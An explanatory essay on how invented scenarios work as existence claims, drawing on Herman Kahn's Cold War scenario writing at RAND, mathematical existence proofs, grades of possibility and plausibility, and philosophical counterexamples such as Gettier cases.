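# Scenarios as existence theorems: what an invented sequence of events can and cannot show

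## What is a scenario, and what would it mean to call one an existence theorem?

A scenario is a description, in some detail, of a hypothetical sequence of events leading to a stated situation. Military planners, companies and climate researchers write scenarios, mostly to think about futures that they cannot forecast. People also use them in argument. When someone claims that a thing could never happen, an opponent describes it happening step by step and asks which step is impossible. Herman Kahn, the American defence analyst who did most to establish the method, compared scenarios used this way to existence theorems, with which mathematicians establish that at least one thing of a given kind exists. The two kinds of argument have the same logical form, but they differ in how someone can check the example.

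### Definitions

Probably the most widely accepted definition of a scenario comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. A scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". A picture of the world in 2050 with no account of how it came about is not a sequence, so it does not qualify. "Could lead plausibly" is weaker than "will lead", and Kahn and Wiener insisted that a scenario is not a predictive device. They valued plausibility highly but warned against keeping only to the most conventional or probable situations.

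*Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967) quotes Amrom Katz's definition of a scenario as "a short, usually fanciful and arguable account" of the events leading to a future war. The word "arguable" is useful because a scenario that nobody can argue with step by step doesn't help settle whether something could happen.

Definitions multiplied after that, and so did complaints about confusion. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, checked the complaints by searching the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept 77 as usable definitions and counted the words in them. They concluded that writers in the field agree more than they admit. A scenario concerns the future, deals with forces largely outside its users' control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of scenarios that differ meaningfully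 from one another.

Kahn and Wiener's wording leaves out two of these properties. It is not limited to the future, so a story about how the Suez crisis might have ended differently also counts, and they had such stories in mind. It also does not require a set of scenarios. A planner facing an unknown future wants several contrasting stories, but one story is enough to show that an outcome is reachable.

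Spaniol and Rowland listed the 26 most common words in the 77 definitions. "Possible" appeared 26 times, "plausible" 19 times and "consistent" 16 times, but "probable" did not make the list. This may be partly because their sample came mainly from the Intuitive Logics school of scenario planning, whose members judge rigour by plausibility. Other schools work with probable or preferred futures.

### Existence theorems and witnesses

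An existence theorem is a proved statement that at least one thing of a given kind exists. A simple example is "There is an even prime number." A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The number 2 is even, and its only divisors are 1 and 2, which proves the theorem. Mathematicians call the 2 in this proof a witness, meaning an example that makes an existence claim true.

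The witness, 2, also disproves the opposite claim, that all primes are odd. One counterexample is enough, even though 2 is the only even prime among infinitely many odd ones, since every larger even number is divisible by 2. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which claims only that an even prime exists and not that even primes are common.

Some existence proofs produce no witness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both give a standard example in their entries titled *Constructive Mathematics*. An irrational number, such as the square root of 2, is one that no fraction of whole numbers equals. The example concerns whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational.

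Take √2 raised to the power √2. This number is either rational or irrational, and the proof works without anyone knowing which. If it is rational, the answer is yes, with √2 as both the base and the power. If it is irrational, use it as a new base and raise it to the power √2 once more. A power of a power multiplies the exponents, so

(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2,

and 2 is rational. Either way a suitable pair of numbers exists. A reader who has followed every line still cannot say which pair it is.

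A different proof, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supplies a witness with √2 as the base and log₂9 as the exponent. Log₂9 is the power to which 2 must be raised to give 9. Since √2 is 2 to the power one half, the result is the square root of 9, which is 3. Log₂9 is irrational because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2 to the power p would equal 9 to the power q, and an even number would equal an odd one. According to the same entry, √2^√2 is also irrational, but that requires a separate proof.

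Constructive mathematicians accept an existence proof only if it shows how to construct the object. They read "there exists" as "we can construct", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Classical mathematicians also accept proofs that show only that the object must exist.

### A course of events as a witness

Aligica, in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*, credits Kahn with the idea that a scenario can serve as an "existence theorem", an example by which an analyst tests or demonstrates that some sequence of events is plausible or technically feasible. Spaniol and Rowland file the phrase among the rhetorical devices of futures studies, next to "future history" and "memory of the future". It has more content than that company suggests. Written out, the claim behind such a scenario is:

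*There is a course of events S such that S begins in the present situation, S breaks none of the constraints C, and S ends in the outcome O.*

The constraints might be the laws of physics, someone's money and equipment, or the known aims of a government. The scenario is the proposed S, or witness. The opposing impossibility claim is that no such S exists. One acceptable S would refute it, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd.

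People can also argue that an outcome is possible without giving a witness. An insurer whose records show that a certain type of dam occasionally fails has reason to think that a particular dam of that type can fail, without saying how. A scenario describes one way the outcome could happen, which gives critics something specific to attack.

Climate research provides a real example. Most scenarios that hold global warming to 1.5°C assume that people will remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and critics doubted that anyone could do this on such a scale. Grubler and colleagues responded in 2018 with a scenario in which the most efficient ways of using energy spread rapidly across the world. They used it to argue that the target can be reached with no carbon removal beyond planting forests. This is an existence claim, and the scenario is its witness. *The feasibility of climate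 action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) recounts this exchange and explains how the witness might fail. The underlying model may leave out obstacles to such a rapid spread. It may also leave out the rebound effect, where people respond to cheaper energy services by using more of them. If either omission is serious enough, the scenario could not be carried out.

Nobody can raise doubts of that kind about the number 2. The definition of a prime contains everything needed to determine whether 2 is prime, and anyone who works through it gets the same answer. The steps of a scenario cannot be checked this way. Even a long scenario leaves out nearly all the facts of the situation, and any one of them might block a step. People know the causal rules that link one event to the next only roughly. And where a step depends on somebody's decision, the standard for checking it is a matter of opinion. Kahn and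 Wiener wrote that for a scenario to seem plausible, its characters must behave as analysts and policy-makers are likely to believe such people would behave.

So informed people can judge a scenario but cannot verify it. Giving critics a written scenario tests whether the outcome is plausible, but it proves nothing. In the idea that Aligica takes from Kahn, the verb "test" is therefore safe, but "demonstrate" claims too much. The size of the overclaim depends on the scenario's steps. Calculation can go a long way toward checking a scenario if the steps are all matters of engineering, but not if they are decisions by governments in a crisis.

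In *Scenarios and the Growth of Knowledge*, Aligica (2005) classes scenarios as thought experiments and asks what kind of knowledge, if any, such speculation could produce. His description of the procedure in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios* suggests a modest answer. The writer temporarily treats an uncertain supposition as true and works out what would follow. The result is conditional on the supposition and on every step the writer took from it to the outcome.

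This makes the existence-theorem use of scenarios stricter than some others. If one step in a scenario offered as a witness fails, the scenario fails, however credible the other steps are. The author can look for a replacement, but it has to stand up to the same questions. DeWeerd, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, thought that in a well-developed scenario the credibility of the rest makes up for one weak element. He may well be right about settings for war games, which were his main concern, but he is wrong about scenarios offered as witnesses.

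### Consistent, possible, plausible, probable

Critics of a scenario may be asking for different things, and their words do not always make clear which. Jewell and Cherp found that writers use "plausible" and "possible" to mean anything from nearly "probable" to nearly "feasible", which Jewell and Cherp define as do-able under realistic assumptions. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) surveys the history of both terms and the confusions around them. It helps to distinguish four grades of demand, from the weakest to the strongest. Jewell and Cherp explain several such terms with an example about a woman, Anna, and a lake, and their example can be extended to cover all four grades.

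A story is consistent if no part of it contradicts another. A story in which Anna walks across open water in July and reaches the far shore with dry feet is consistent but physically impossible.

A course of events is possible, relative to a set of constraints, if those constraints don't rule it out. For example, the basic laws of physics allow Anna, who has never swum more than one length of a pool, to swim across a lake at her first attempt. Her swim may not be possible if the constraints also include what doctors know about exhaustion and cold water. Anyone who calls a course of events possible in an argument should therefore say which constraints they mean.

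A course of events is plausible if informed people judge that it could happen, given what they know of causes and motives. In Jewell and Cherp's example, Anna gets a boat, learns to sail and crosses the lake. Anyone who knows about boats would find this plausible.

A probable event is one with a high probability. In one version of the example, Anna will probably cross soon because she already has a boat, can sail it and needs something from the other side.

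People most often overlook the difference between plausible and probable. The story of the boat and the sailing lessons is plausible even if only one person in a thousand in Anna's position ever buys a boat. Plausibility is also the only one of the four that is a judgement, so it can be mistaken. *Time and Possibility*, an essay on a University of Turku research blog, defines a plausible event as one that follows from credible generalisations and a credible description of the present, but its author concedes that what people find credible may not match reality.

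DeWeerd's advice to scenario writers fits three of the grades. He wanted no inner contradictions, no reversal of the law of gravity and no great unexplained leaps. He did not ask for high probability, and he told a story to show why. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote the opening of a war game in which Japan started a war with the United States by launching a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers told him this was too improbable to base an exercise on, but the attack came about a year later.

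The anecdote is weak evidence that dismissed scenarios deserve belief, since people remember the one that came true and forget the rest. Low probability can be a fair reason not to base an exercise on a scenario, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. The officers' objection would have had this limit even if Japan had never attacked.

### Two pumping stations

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A city gets its water from two pumping stations, A and B. Either can supply the whole city, and the storage tanks hold too little to matter. The water company claims that the city cannot lose its water for two days. A critic answers with this scenario:

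The company has closed Station A for maintenance. A storm cuts the power at Station B, and B's emergency generator fails. Floods keep the repair crew from reaching B until the third day. Engineers begin at once to put A back into service, but reopening it takes more than two days, so the city has no water for two days.

The company's claim is persuasive because two separate stations seem unlikely to fail together. In the critic's story, this is less of a coincidence than it seems, because the company itself took A out of service and a single storm caused both the power cut and the floods.

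The story is consistent. It would be inconsistent if it described the work at A as a filter change that a fitter can undo in an hour, and then had the reopening take three days. It is also possible, since neither the laws of physics nor the description of the city rules it out. People who know the pumps, the generator and the road would have to decide whether it is plausible. They can check some of it, since a maintenance plan should show how long A needs to reopen and a flood map should show whether the road to B goes under water. They can only use their judgement about whether the generator would fail on that particular night. The story contains no information about how probable the whole sequence is.

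Suppose the maintenance plan shows that engineers can have A running again in thirty hours. The scenario then fails at its last step, even though the first four are sound, so it doesn't refute the company's claim. Its failure doesn't prove the claim either, because the critic may offer another scenario in which A has a cracked pump casing and the nearest replacement is a week away.

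## Why did defence analysts start writing invented histories?

People judging the pumping-station scenario can consult a maintenance plan, a flood map and years of storm records. The American analysts who turned scenario writing into a method had no comparable evidence. In the 1950s the US Air Force was paying RAND to help it plan for nuclear war, and no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. Galison (2014), in *The Future of Scenarios*, quotes Kahn's 1962 remark that thermonuclear wars are "fortunately, unexperienced events". Kahn added that the crises that might lead to them were almost equally unexperienced.

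The analysts disagreed about how likely nuclear war was. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND, describes a mostly male staff, many of whom had fled or lived through the Second World War. Some thought nuclear war possible, some probable and some almost inevitable, and their views kept changing. An analyst's view of the odds determined what he considered a logical response in a nuclear crisis.

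### Planning without experience

In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, which began as a lecture for Air Force audiences, Kahn and Mann (1957) explained why planners could no longer rely on experience. They borrowed a comparison from Bernard Brodie, a colleague at RAND. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and fought as well as most of the ships around it. An admiral of his day could spend a lifetime learning his trade without fear that its basic conditions would change. Kahn and Mann thought a civilian with a theory had little to offer someone with that much experience.

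By the Second World War much of the equipment was so new that nobody had experience with it. Civilian scientists worked out how many ships to put in a convoy or how to aim depth charges, and their answers often worked better than existing practice. But they knew what equipment they had and what it was for. The "systems analysts" who followed them at RAND had to design forces for five to fifteen years ahead and also decide under what conditions anyone would use them. Kahn and Mann admitted that competent, honest people often did this badly.

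They distinguished three kinds of conclusion an adviser might offer. An intuitive judgement rests on someone's experience, and its reasoning stays hidden. A considered opinion has explicit, usually quantitative reasoning, so listeners have some chance of forming their own opinion from the same material. A technical "fact" is a conclusion that other people can check by repeating the experiment or calculation.

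Their example is a general who wants to drop more bombs on the enemy in the next thirty days. His analyst collects technical facts about the pilots, the planes and the enemy's defences, then gives his considered opinion that the general has two options. He can double the bombs on target if he accepts losing three times as many planes, or triple them if he accepts losing ten times as many, with margins of error of 20 or 30 per cent. The general chooses to triple them because he thinks the bombs are worth most of his air force. He could have made the opposite choice with the same information, so his choice is an intuitive judgement.

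At best, a scenario is a considered opinion that rests partly on intuitive judgements. Its steps are set out openly, so a sceptic can point to the one they doubt. Technical facts can support the engineering steps, but the writer usually relies on intuitive judgement for the human decisions, and putting the events in order does not show why one should follow from another. At worst, a scenario is what Kahn and Mann said a bad considered opinion could be, a long rationalisation of something the author had already decided. They wanted analysts to label a conclusion a conjecture unless explicit and ordinarily quantitative analysis supported it, and most scenarios would get that label.

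The missing numbers matter more for some claims than for others. Kahn and Mann pointed out that the general would have learned almost nothing from an analyst who promised "a fair number more bombs" for the loss of "many planes". He needed quantities to weigh one against the other. The claim that a war could start by a certain route contains no quantity, so a scenario without numbers can support it. Deciding how much to spend on blocking that route is more like the general's decision, which required quantities.

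### From two sentences to thirty pages

Kahn and Mann would have liked to run a series of real wars, restoring everything to its original condition after each one. That was impossible, so analysts worked on paper. One RAND exercise followed a bomber attack step by step, with a probability attached to most of the steps. The enemy's radar might detect and track a plane but fail to identify it. A fighter sent to investigate might turn back with a fault, or its pilot might make a mistake.

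This is already a sequence of events that experts can argue with. But it starts with the bombers on their way and doesn't explain why a government sent them.

According to DeWeerd, early war games about general nuclear war often began with only a statement that the Soviet Union had launched an atomic attack on the United States at a given time, or the other way round. Players accepted this because the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and the two bomber forces seemed to be all that counted. Nobody asked about allies, neutral countries or the United Nations.

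A two-sentence scenario was no longer enough once the Soviet Union could seriously harm the United States. Planners then had to think about limited war, in which each side holds back some of its weapons or keeps the fighting to one region. Players in a game about such a war have to know what each government wants, what losses it will accept and on what terms it would stop. DeWeerd remembered a game with no opening scenario and no political players, in which the man playing Britain answered a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado. Scenario writers began to supply political background, and later to describe the factions inside each country.

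The change also affects what a scenario can show. A two-sentence opening begins with the attack, so it can show what might follow an attack but not that one could come about from the present situation. To show that, a scenario has to include the leaders' decisions, which may be the hardest part to make convincing. *Politically Unthinkable* asks whether scenarios of nuclear use would lose their plausibility if they included the political developments that lead a government to use nuclear weapons or refrain from using them.

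The word "scenario" came from show business. DeWeerd first heard a soldier use it in the summer of 1944, at the headquarters of the US Army Ground Forces, when Lieutenant General Ben Lear asked for the "scenario" of a recent military event. DeWeerd, then a major on the staff of the *Infantry Journal*, knew the word only from radio and film scripts and thought Lear was joking. Lear meant a real event, but by the 1960s defence analysts mostly used the word for an invented crisis, and Amrom Katz joked that scenarios about the past "are called history". The official dictionary of American military terms still had no entry for the word in 1964.

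By then scenarios had reached Congress. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, introduced his programmes with a description of the world situation, often thirty printed pages long, and asked members to consider his proposals against it. In 1964 Congressman Melvin Laird asked him how he chose the size and shape of the armed forces. McNamara answered that he did not use cost-effectiveness calculations alone and relied more and more on analysis of possible political-military conflicts, which meant that invented crises once used as settings for games were now helping him decide which forces to buy.

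Scenario thinking is older than RAND. McKiernan, in *Scenario Thinking*, traces it to ancient civilisations and uses archives to show early work in British public policy that many histories of the subject leave out. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, credits the modern planning tool to Kahn and his associates at RAND, who showed the Air Force several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and the different outcomes they could lead to.

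### Seven uses

Kahn listed five advantages of scenarios in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). Five years later, after he had left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, he and Wiener expanded the list to seven:

1. Scenarios draw attention to a wider range of possibilities. Kahn and Wiener wanted to break the habit of "carry-over" thinking, in which people who know perfectly well that 2000 will differ from 1965 go on planning as though it won't.
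2. They dramatise the possibilities they deal with. Kahn and Wiener added in brackets that they may do little or nothing for the others.
3. They force the analyst to deal with details. No one set of details seems especially worth studying, so an analyst who stays with abstractions studies none, when even a few arbitrary cases could help.
4. They show psychological, social, economic, cultural, political and military factors acting together, including the personalities of individual leaders.
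5. They illustrate a principle, sometimes in oversimplified form, that people might miss if they took all their examples from the complicated and controversial real world.
6. They let people explore other ways in which real crises, such as Suez or Berlin, might have turned out.
7. They serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce.

The five advantages of 1962, as Galison summarises them, do not include the seventh use, even though defence analysts started writing invented histories because they had too few real cases.

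A scene from the 1962 book illustrates the third and fourth uses. Kahn imagines a Soviet general urging Khrushchev to launch a surprise attack. The general explains that pressing three hundred buttons would give them a good chance of escaping unharmed. Khrushchev worries about spies and defectors. The general assures him that every officer in the force has a family and knows what will happen to them if he fires early. Khrushchev still doesn't like it. He imagines telephoning the order to fire and reaching an officer who keeps complaining of a bad line. When he threatens to have the man boiled in oil, the officer thanks him and says that this time he clearly heard the order not to fire.

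The sketch is comic, but an analyst who wrote only "the Soviet Union attacks" would never have thought of the officer on the telephone. The sketch is also an objection to the scenario that contains it, because the plan looks good on paper but may fail if someone at the far end of the line does not want to start a war. The scene is not evidence of how often officers behave like that, since Kahn invented the reluctant officer as well as the confident general.

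The fifth use carries a risk that Kahn knew from experience. Simplifying an example makes the principle easier to see, but apparently it also makes it easier for an audience to forget that the figures are invented. In 1957 Kahn and Mann worked through an example with an imaginary air force, two enemy airfields and made-up numbers, and insisted that it was only a "toy". They wrote that they still bore scars from an occasion when they had not given this warning forcibly enough.

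None of the seven uses is to prove that something can happen. The first comes closest, since a scenario widens the range of possibilities only if readers accept the new one as possible. The others mostly concern attention, teaching and the analyst's own discipline, and a scenario can serve those purposes even if one of its steps turns out to be impossible.

### Paranoid, or divorced from reality?

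Kahn and Wiener replied to two criticisms. The first was that only a paranoid person could think up the plots and provocations in political-military scenarios. They answered that such events happen in the real world, and that a planner's job is to take an interest in the many ways things can go wrong. They conceded that a particular scenario might well contain paranoid ideas, but said readers should judge this by the scenario's plausibility and allow for cases where a decision-maker really is somewhat paranoid.

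This is sound as an answer to a remark about personality, because whether a sequence of events could happen does not depend on the character of the person who describes it. Kahn (1962) had already made the point more bluntly in *In Defense of Thinking*. People suspected that a man who studied war must like war, and he compared this to suspecting surgeons of being repressed sadists. Even if that were true of surgeons, he wrote, the surgery could still be useful.

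The reply does not answer a stronger version of the criticism. Planners who are paid to imagine what can go wrong will fill their files with disasters. Each may be plausible, but together they misrepresent what usually happens in a crisis. An existence claim is unaffected, because it needs only one case, however the author chose it. But someone who reads the whole file can be badly misled about how dangerous the world is.

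Acting on suspicion can also make it come true, as Kahn himself had explained. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of passages from his books on nuclear strategy, includes his 1960 warning about two countries that are each vulnerable to a first strike. Even a minor crisis or accident could set off what he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking because it expects the other to. Kahn therefore wanted the United States to avoid looking trigger-happy. A planner who prepares for every imaginable Soviet plot may end up with forces that look to Moscow like part of an American plot. Unjustified distrust can do this harm even if every scenario in the file is possible.

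The second criticism was that scenarios may be so divorced from reality that they are misleading and therefore dangerous. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* reports a similar complaint about Kahn, that he was thinking about the unknowable. Kahn and Wiener replied that scenarios are not used to predict the future, and that because the future is partly unknowable, it is hard to see how critics can be certain that a scenario diverges from it. They argued that critics who find a particular scenario unrealistic should criticise that scenario, not the method. They added that even a bad scenario can help a discussion by showing that some possibility is unrealistic.

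The argument that critics cannot dismiss a scenario because nobody knows the future is weaker than it looks. The scenario's author does not know the future either, and so cannot know that the story bears any relation to it. Critics can also often reject a scenario without knowing the future, because many scenarios get facts about the present wrong, such as the contents of a maintenance plan. Kahn and Wiener allowed for this when they wrote that a plausible scenario must start from some reasonable version of the present.

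The reply about prediction holds as long as the scenario's author claims only that something could happen, because that claim isn't weakened if the events never occur. Millett reports that Kahn consistently called his scenarios strictly hypothetical and had no use for probabilities in them.

But whether something is a prediction depends partly on what people do with it. Suppose a shelter programme costs $1 billion, would prevent $100 billion of damage in one kind of attack, and would do no good otherwise. Counting only the money, the programme is worth buying if the attack has at least one chance in a hundred of happening. At one chance in a million, the expected saving is only $100,000. A planner who shows Congress a scenario of the attack and then asks for the billion may never mention a probability, but the request makes financial sense only if the probability is at least one in a hundred.

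RAND's *Outline of a Study for the Plans Analysis Section* concedes that even broad judgements about the likelihood of different conflicts are hazardous. Leaving out numerical estimates does not avoid this problem because, as the paper points out, any analysis bearing on the choice of weapons already contains some crude probability judgements. The paper adds that making them explicit gives analysts a chance to make them less crude.

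*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the American magazine *Dissent*, accused Kahn of arguing from the fact that apparently anything can happen in war to a demand for "endless resources", and of giving no reason to believe that any of his scenarios were likely. The criticism is hostile and perhaps unfair to Kahn, who also warned in 1962 against assuming that the worst was inevitable. But the article is right that the possibility of an event doesn't justify spending on it without some claim about how likely it is.

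Millett, who worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, found that leaving out probabilities did not make people treat scenarios equally. Teams and executives favoured the ones they found most interesting, which tended to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. He made his living from a method that uses probabilities, so he was not neutral, but the observation is plausible. It also weakens the advice to criticise particular scenarios rather than the method. If people tend to give extra weight to the stories that interest them, checking each story for errors will not correct that bias.

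### Did Kahn compare scenarios to existence theorems?

Aligica says that Kahn made the comparison. It does not appear among Kahn's five advantages of 1962 or Kahn and Wiener's seven uses of 1967, nor in the passages that Wohlstetter chose from the books of 1960, 1962 and 1965. It would fit naturally in the 1962 book's chapter "Some Strange Aids to Thought", which Shuttleworth, in the hostile review *Closed System*, describes as an account of Kahn's three main procedures. In the sentence Shuttleworth quotes, Kahn says that abstract models bring out elementary principles more clearly than real examples do. This claim about clarity would hold even if nothing in the world matched the model.

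Aligica may well be right, since Kahn had a background in applied mathematics and would have known the phrase. But the claim that Kahn drew the comparison himself rests only on Aligica's word, so it is best treated as a secondhand report. The comparison is best treated as an analogy that fits much of what Kahn did.

The comparison with existence theorems fits Kahn's work because he spent much of his time attacking claims of impossibility. In 1960 he complained that people believed all-out war to be impossible, or more accurately inconceivable, because they desperately wanted to believe it. In 1962 he wrote that nuclear war might seem insane or highly unlikely "but it is not impossible". His book *On Escalation* (1965) sets out a ladder of forty-four rungs from a low-level crisis to all-out war. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), he called the ladder a generalised or abstract scenario.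 Kahn thought it showed that many fairly continuous paths lead from bottom to top and that nobody is bound to follow any of them, which makes it a claim about existence rather than a forecast.

Kahn used the same kind of argument against the opposite belief, held by many people, that a nuclear war must end in near-total devastation, with both sides firing everything at once. According to Shuttleworth, he described other wars, such as one in which the two sides destroy single cities in turn until one of them calls a halt. If such a war could happen, devastation on that scale is not inevitable.

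Shuttleworth answered that low casualties are easy to arrange on paper. If everyone were evacuated to the moon, he wrote, the two sides could fight a nuclear war on earth with hardly any deaths. The evacuation is logically and physically possible, but no government could carry it out. Kahn's limited wars therefore need stated constraints, including how much civil defence a country can really build and whether frightened leaders would stop after losing a city. Shuttleworth accepted that a war confined to military targets, with less damage than the Second World War, was "theoretically possible", but he thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions beyond that.

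In *On Escalation*, Kahn admitted that no one really knew the probability of things going wrong. He also wrote that no one could put together a completely persuasive story for a hostile and sceptical audience.

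## Which claims can a constructed case refute?

A constructed case is any invented example used in an argument, such as a scenario, a philosopher's thought experiment or an economist's simple model. It can refute some claims completely and have no effect on others, and how persuasive it needs to be depends on the claim it is used against. Philosophers have examined the logic of thought experiments and models more closely than defence analysts have examined the logic of scenarios, so most of the useful arguments come from philosophy.

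### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Logical form | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No possible case is an O | One possible case that is an O |
| Necessity | Every possible A is a B | One possible A that is not a B |
| A plan survives every admissible contingency | For every contingency c in a stated set D, the plan works in c | One contingency in D in which the plan fails |
| Empirical generalisation | Every actual A is a B | One actual A that is not a B |
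| Probability | O has probability p, or O is unlikely | Evidence about how likely O is |

Necessity and impossibility claims are two ways of putting the same thing, because if every possible A is a B, then an A that isn't a B is impossible. For example, if a profitable company can always pay its bills, then a profitable company that can't pay them is impossible. But a furniture maker could spend £800,000 on wood and wages and sell the furniture for £1 million, with customers who have ninety days to pay and workers and suppliers who must be paid within thirty. If it has £100,000 in the bank and nobody will lend it more, it is profitable and cannot pay its bills. This shows that the claim is false, whether or not any such company exists and however often companies get into this position.

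A case can refute a claim about a plan only if it falls within the contingencies the planner promised to cover. Suppose a hospital manager claims that the hospital will keep its power through any mains failure of up to 48 hours. It has generator fuel for 24 hours, and a supplier has promised to deliver more within 12 hours of a call. A critic refutes the claim by describing a 40-hour regional failure in which the supplier cannot deliver because the pumps at its depot run on mains electricity. A 60-hour failure would not refute the claim, though it might be a good reason to buy a bigger tank. If the manager replies that he meant only failures at the hospital, the critic's case no longer refutes his claim, but the claim covers less than the staff probably thought.

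An invented case cannot refute an empirical generalisation. Every president of the United States so far has been a man, and a novel about a woman president doesn't change that. The same novel could refute the claim that no woman can become president, as long as the events in it are possible under American law and politics.

Galileo found a partial exception in *Two New Sciences* (1638). Many people believed that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a large stone that falls at a speed of eight to a small one that falls at four. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at more than eight. The case shows, without an experiment, that people's existing beliefs contradicted each other, but it doesn't show how fast stones actually fall.

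A story about a strike that closes a port does not refute the port manager's claim that such a strike is unlikely this year. It may remind him of a way such a strike could start, but he can't work out from it how much to raise his estimate of the probability.

"That will never happen" can mean that it is impossible or that it is too unlikely to worry about. People who hear a good counterexample to the first claim often say they meant only the second. They may be telling the truth, but they then need evidence about likelihood, which the impossibility claim had seemed to make unnecessary.

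### A definition that fell to ten coins

Philosophers' definitions are a good place to watch a constructed case at work, because a definition is a necessity claim. In the middle of the twentieth century several philosophers, including A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, defined knowledge in roughly the same way. A person knows that something is true if and only if

1. it is true,
2. the person believes it, and
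3. the person is justified in believing it.

"If and only if" means that the three conditions are both necessary (nobody can know something without meeting all three) and sufficient (anyone who meets all three knows it). In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) attacked only the claim that they are sufficient.

He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. He also assumed that if someone is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second thing too.

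In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. So his belief is true, and it is justified because he deduced it from something for which he had strong evidence. But it isn't knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has never counted those.

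Gettier's other case involves no prediction. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. It turns out that Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. Smith again has a justified true belief, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it.

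A defender of the definition has to reject something in the cases themselves; pointing out that such coincidences are rare is not enough. They could say that Smith was not justified, because a company president's word doesn't guarantee anything. But by that standard people are hardly ever justified in believing what others tell them, so the definition would leave us with very little knowledge.

A defender can also repair the definition. A counterexample refutes the definition as stated, and refuting the repaired version takes a new counterexample. Later in 1963, Michael Clark suggested that knowledge must not rest on any false belief. This deals with both cases, because Smith relied on the false beliefs that Jones would get the job and that Jones owned a Ford. In a new case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry drives through a district full of fake barns that are only painted fronts,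 and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes that it is a barn, and he doesn't seem to infer this from anything false. Many philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn, although others disagree.

### Who decides whether Smith knows?

Gettier made the case up, so he could stipulate the coins, the job and the president's promise. Whether Smith has knowledge is a matter of judgement that he couldn't stipulate, and he called it "clear" that Smith doesn't. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) more cautiously describes two apparent cases of justified true belief that don't appear to be knowledge. If those appearances are wrong, the cases don't refute the definition.

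In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether people from different cultures share the judgement. They gave American students a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. They asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

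About three quarters of the students with a Western background said he only believes it. More than half of those with an East Asian background said he really knows it, as did about 60 per cent of those whose families came from the Indian subcontinent. If these results were right, Gettier's refutation might show only how people with a certain upbringing use the word "know". But each of the two non-Western groups had only about two dozen students, so a few different answers would have changed the result.

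In 2015 Hamid Seyedsayamdost, and separately Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, repeated the test and did not find the difference. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States for *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017). In all four countries they found cases of justified true belief that people did not count as knowledge. The researchers suggested that this judgement may belong to a set of basic ideas about knowledge that all humans share.

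The original challenge has therefore lost most of its evidence, but the wider worry about relying on such judgements remains. In *The Folk Conception of Knowledge* (2012), Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman described a man who leaves his watch on a table. While he is in the shower, a burglar replaces it with a different watch. Most of their participants said that the man still knows there is a watch on the table, although many philosophers would treat this as a Gettier case. People's judgements depend on how the luck enters the story, and even if everyone agreed about Smith, they could all be mistaken.

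A constructed case refutes a definition only if the case is possible and the judgement about it is correct. The possibility of Gettier's cases is easy to establish, so people argue about the judgement. With scenarios, people usually argue about the possibility instead. Everyone agrees that a city without water for two days has lost its supply, but they argue about whether it could happen.

### How could he have caught that?

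Sometimes people know that a thing happened but can't see how it was possible. The philosopher of history William Dray discussed this in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Carl Hempel had defended the view, popular at the time, that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given general laws and the circumstances. Dray replied that historians often answer a different question, which is how an event was possible.

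His example is a baseball commentary on the radio. The announcer says that a ball is going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high are baffled, but the people at the ground saw the fielder run up a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform and catch the ball from there.

The ladder removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the catch was impossible, but it doesn't show that they should have expected the catch. The fielder might have stayed on the ground, or climbed the ladder and dropped the ball. Explaining why he caught it, rather than how he could have, would require more information.

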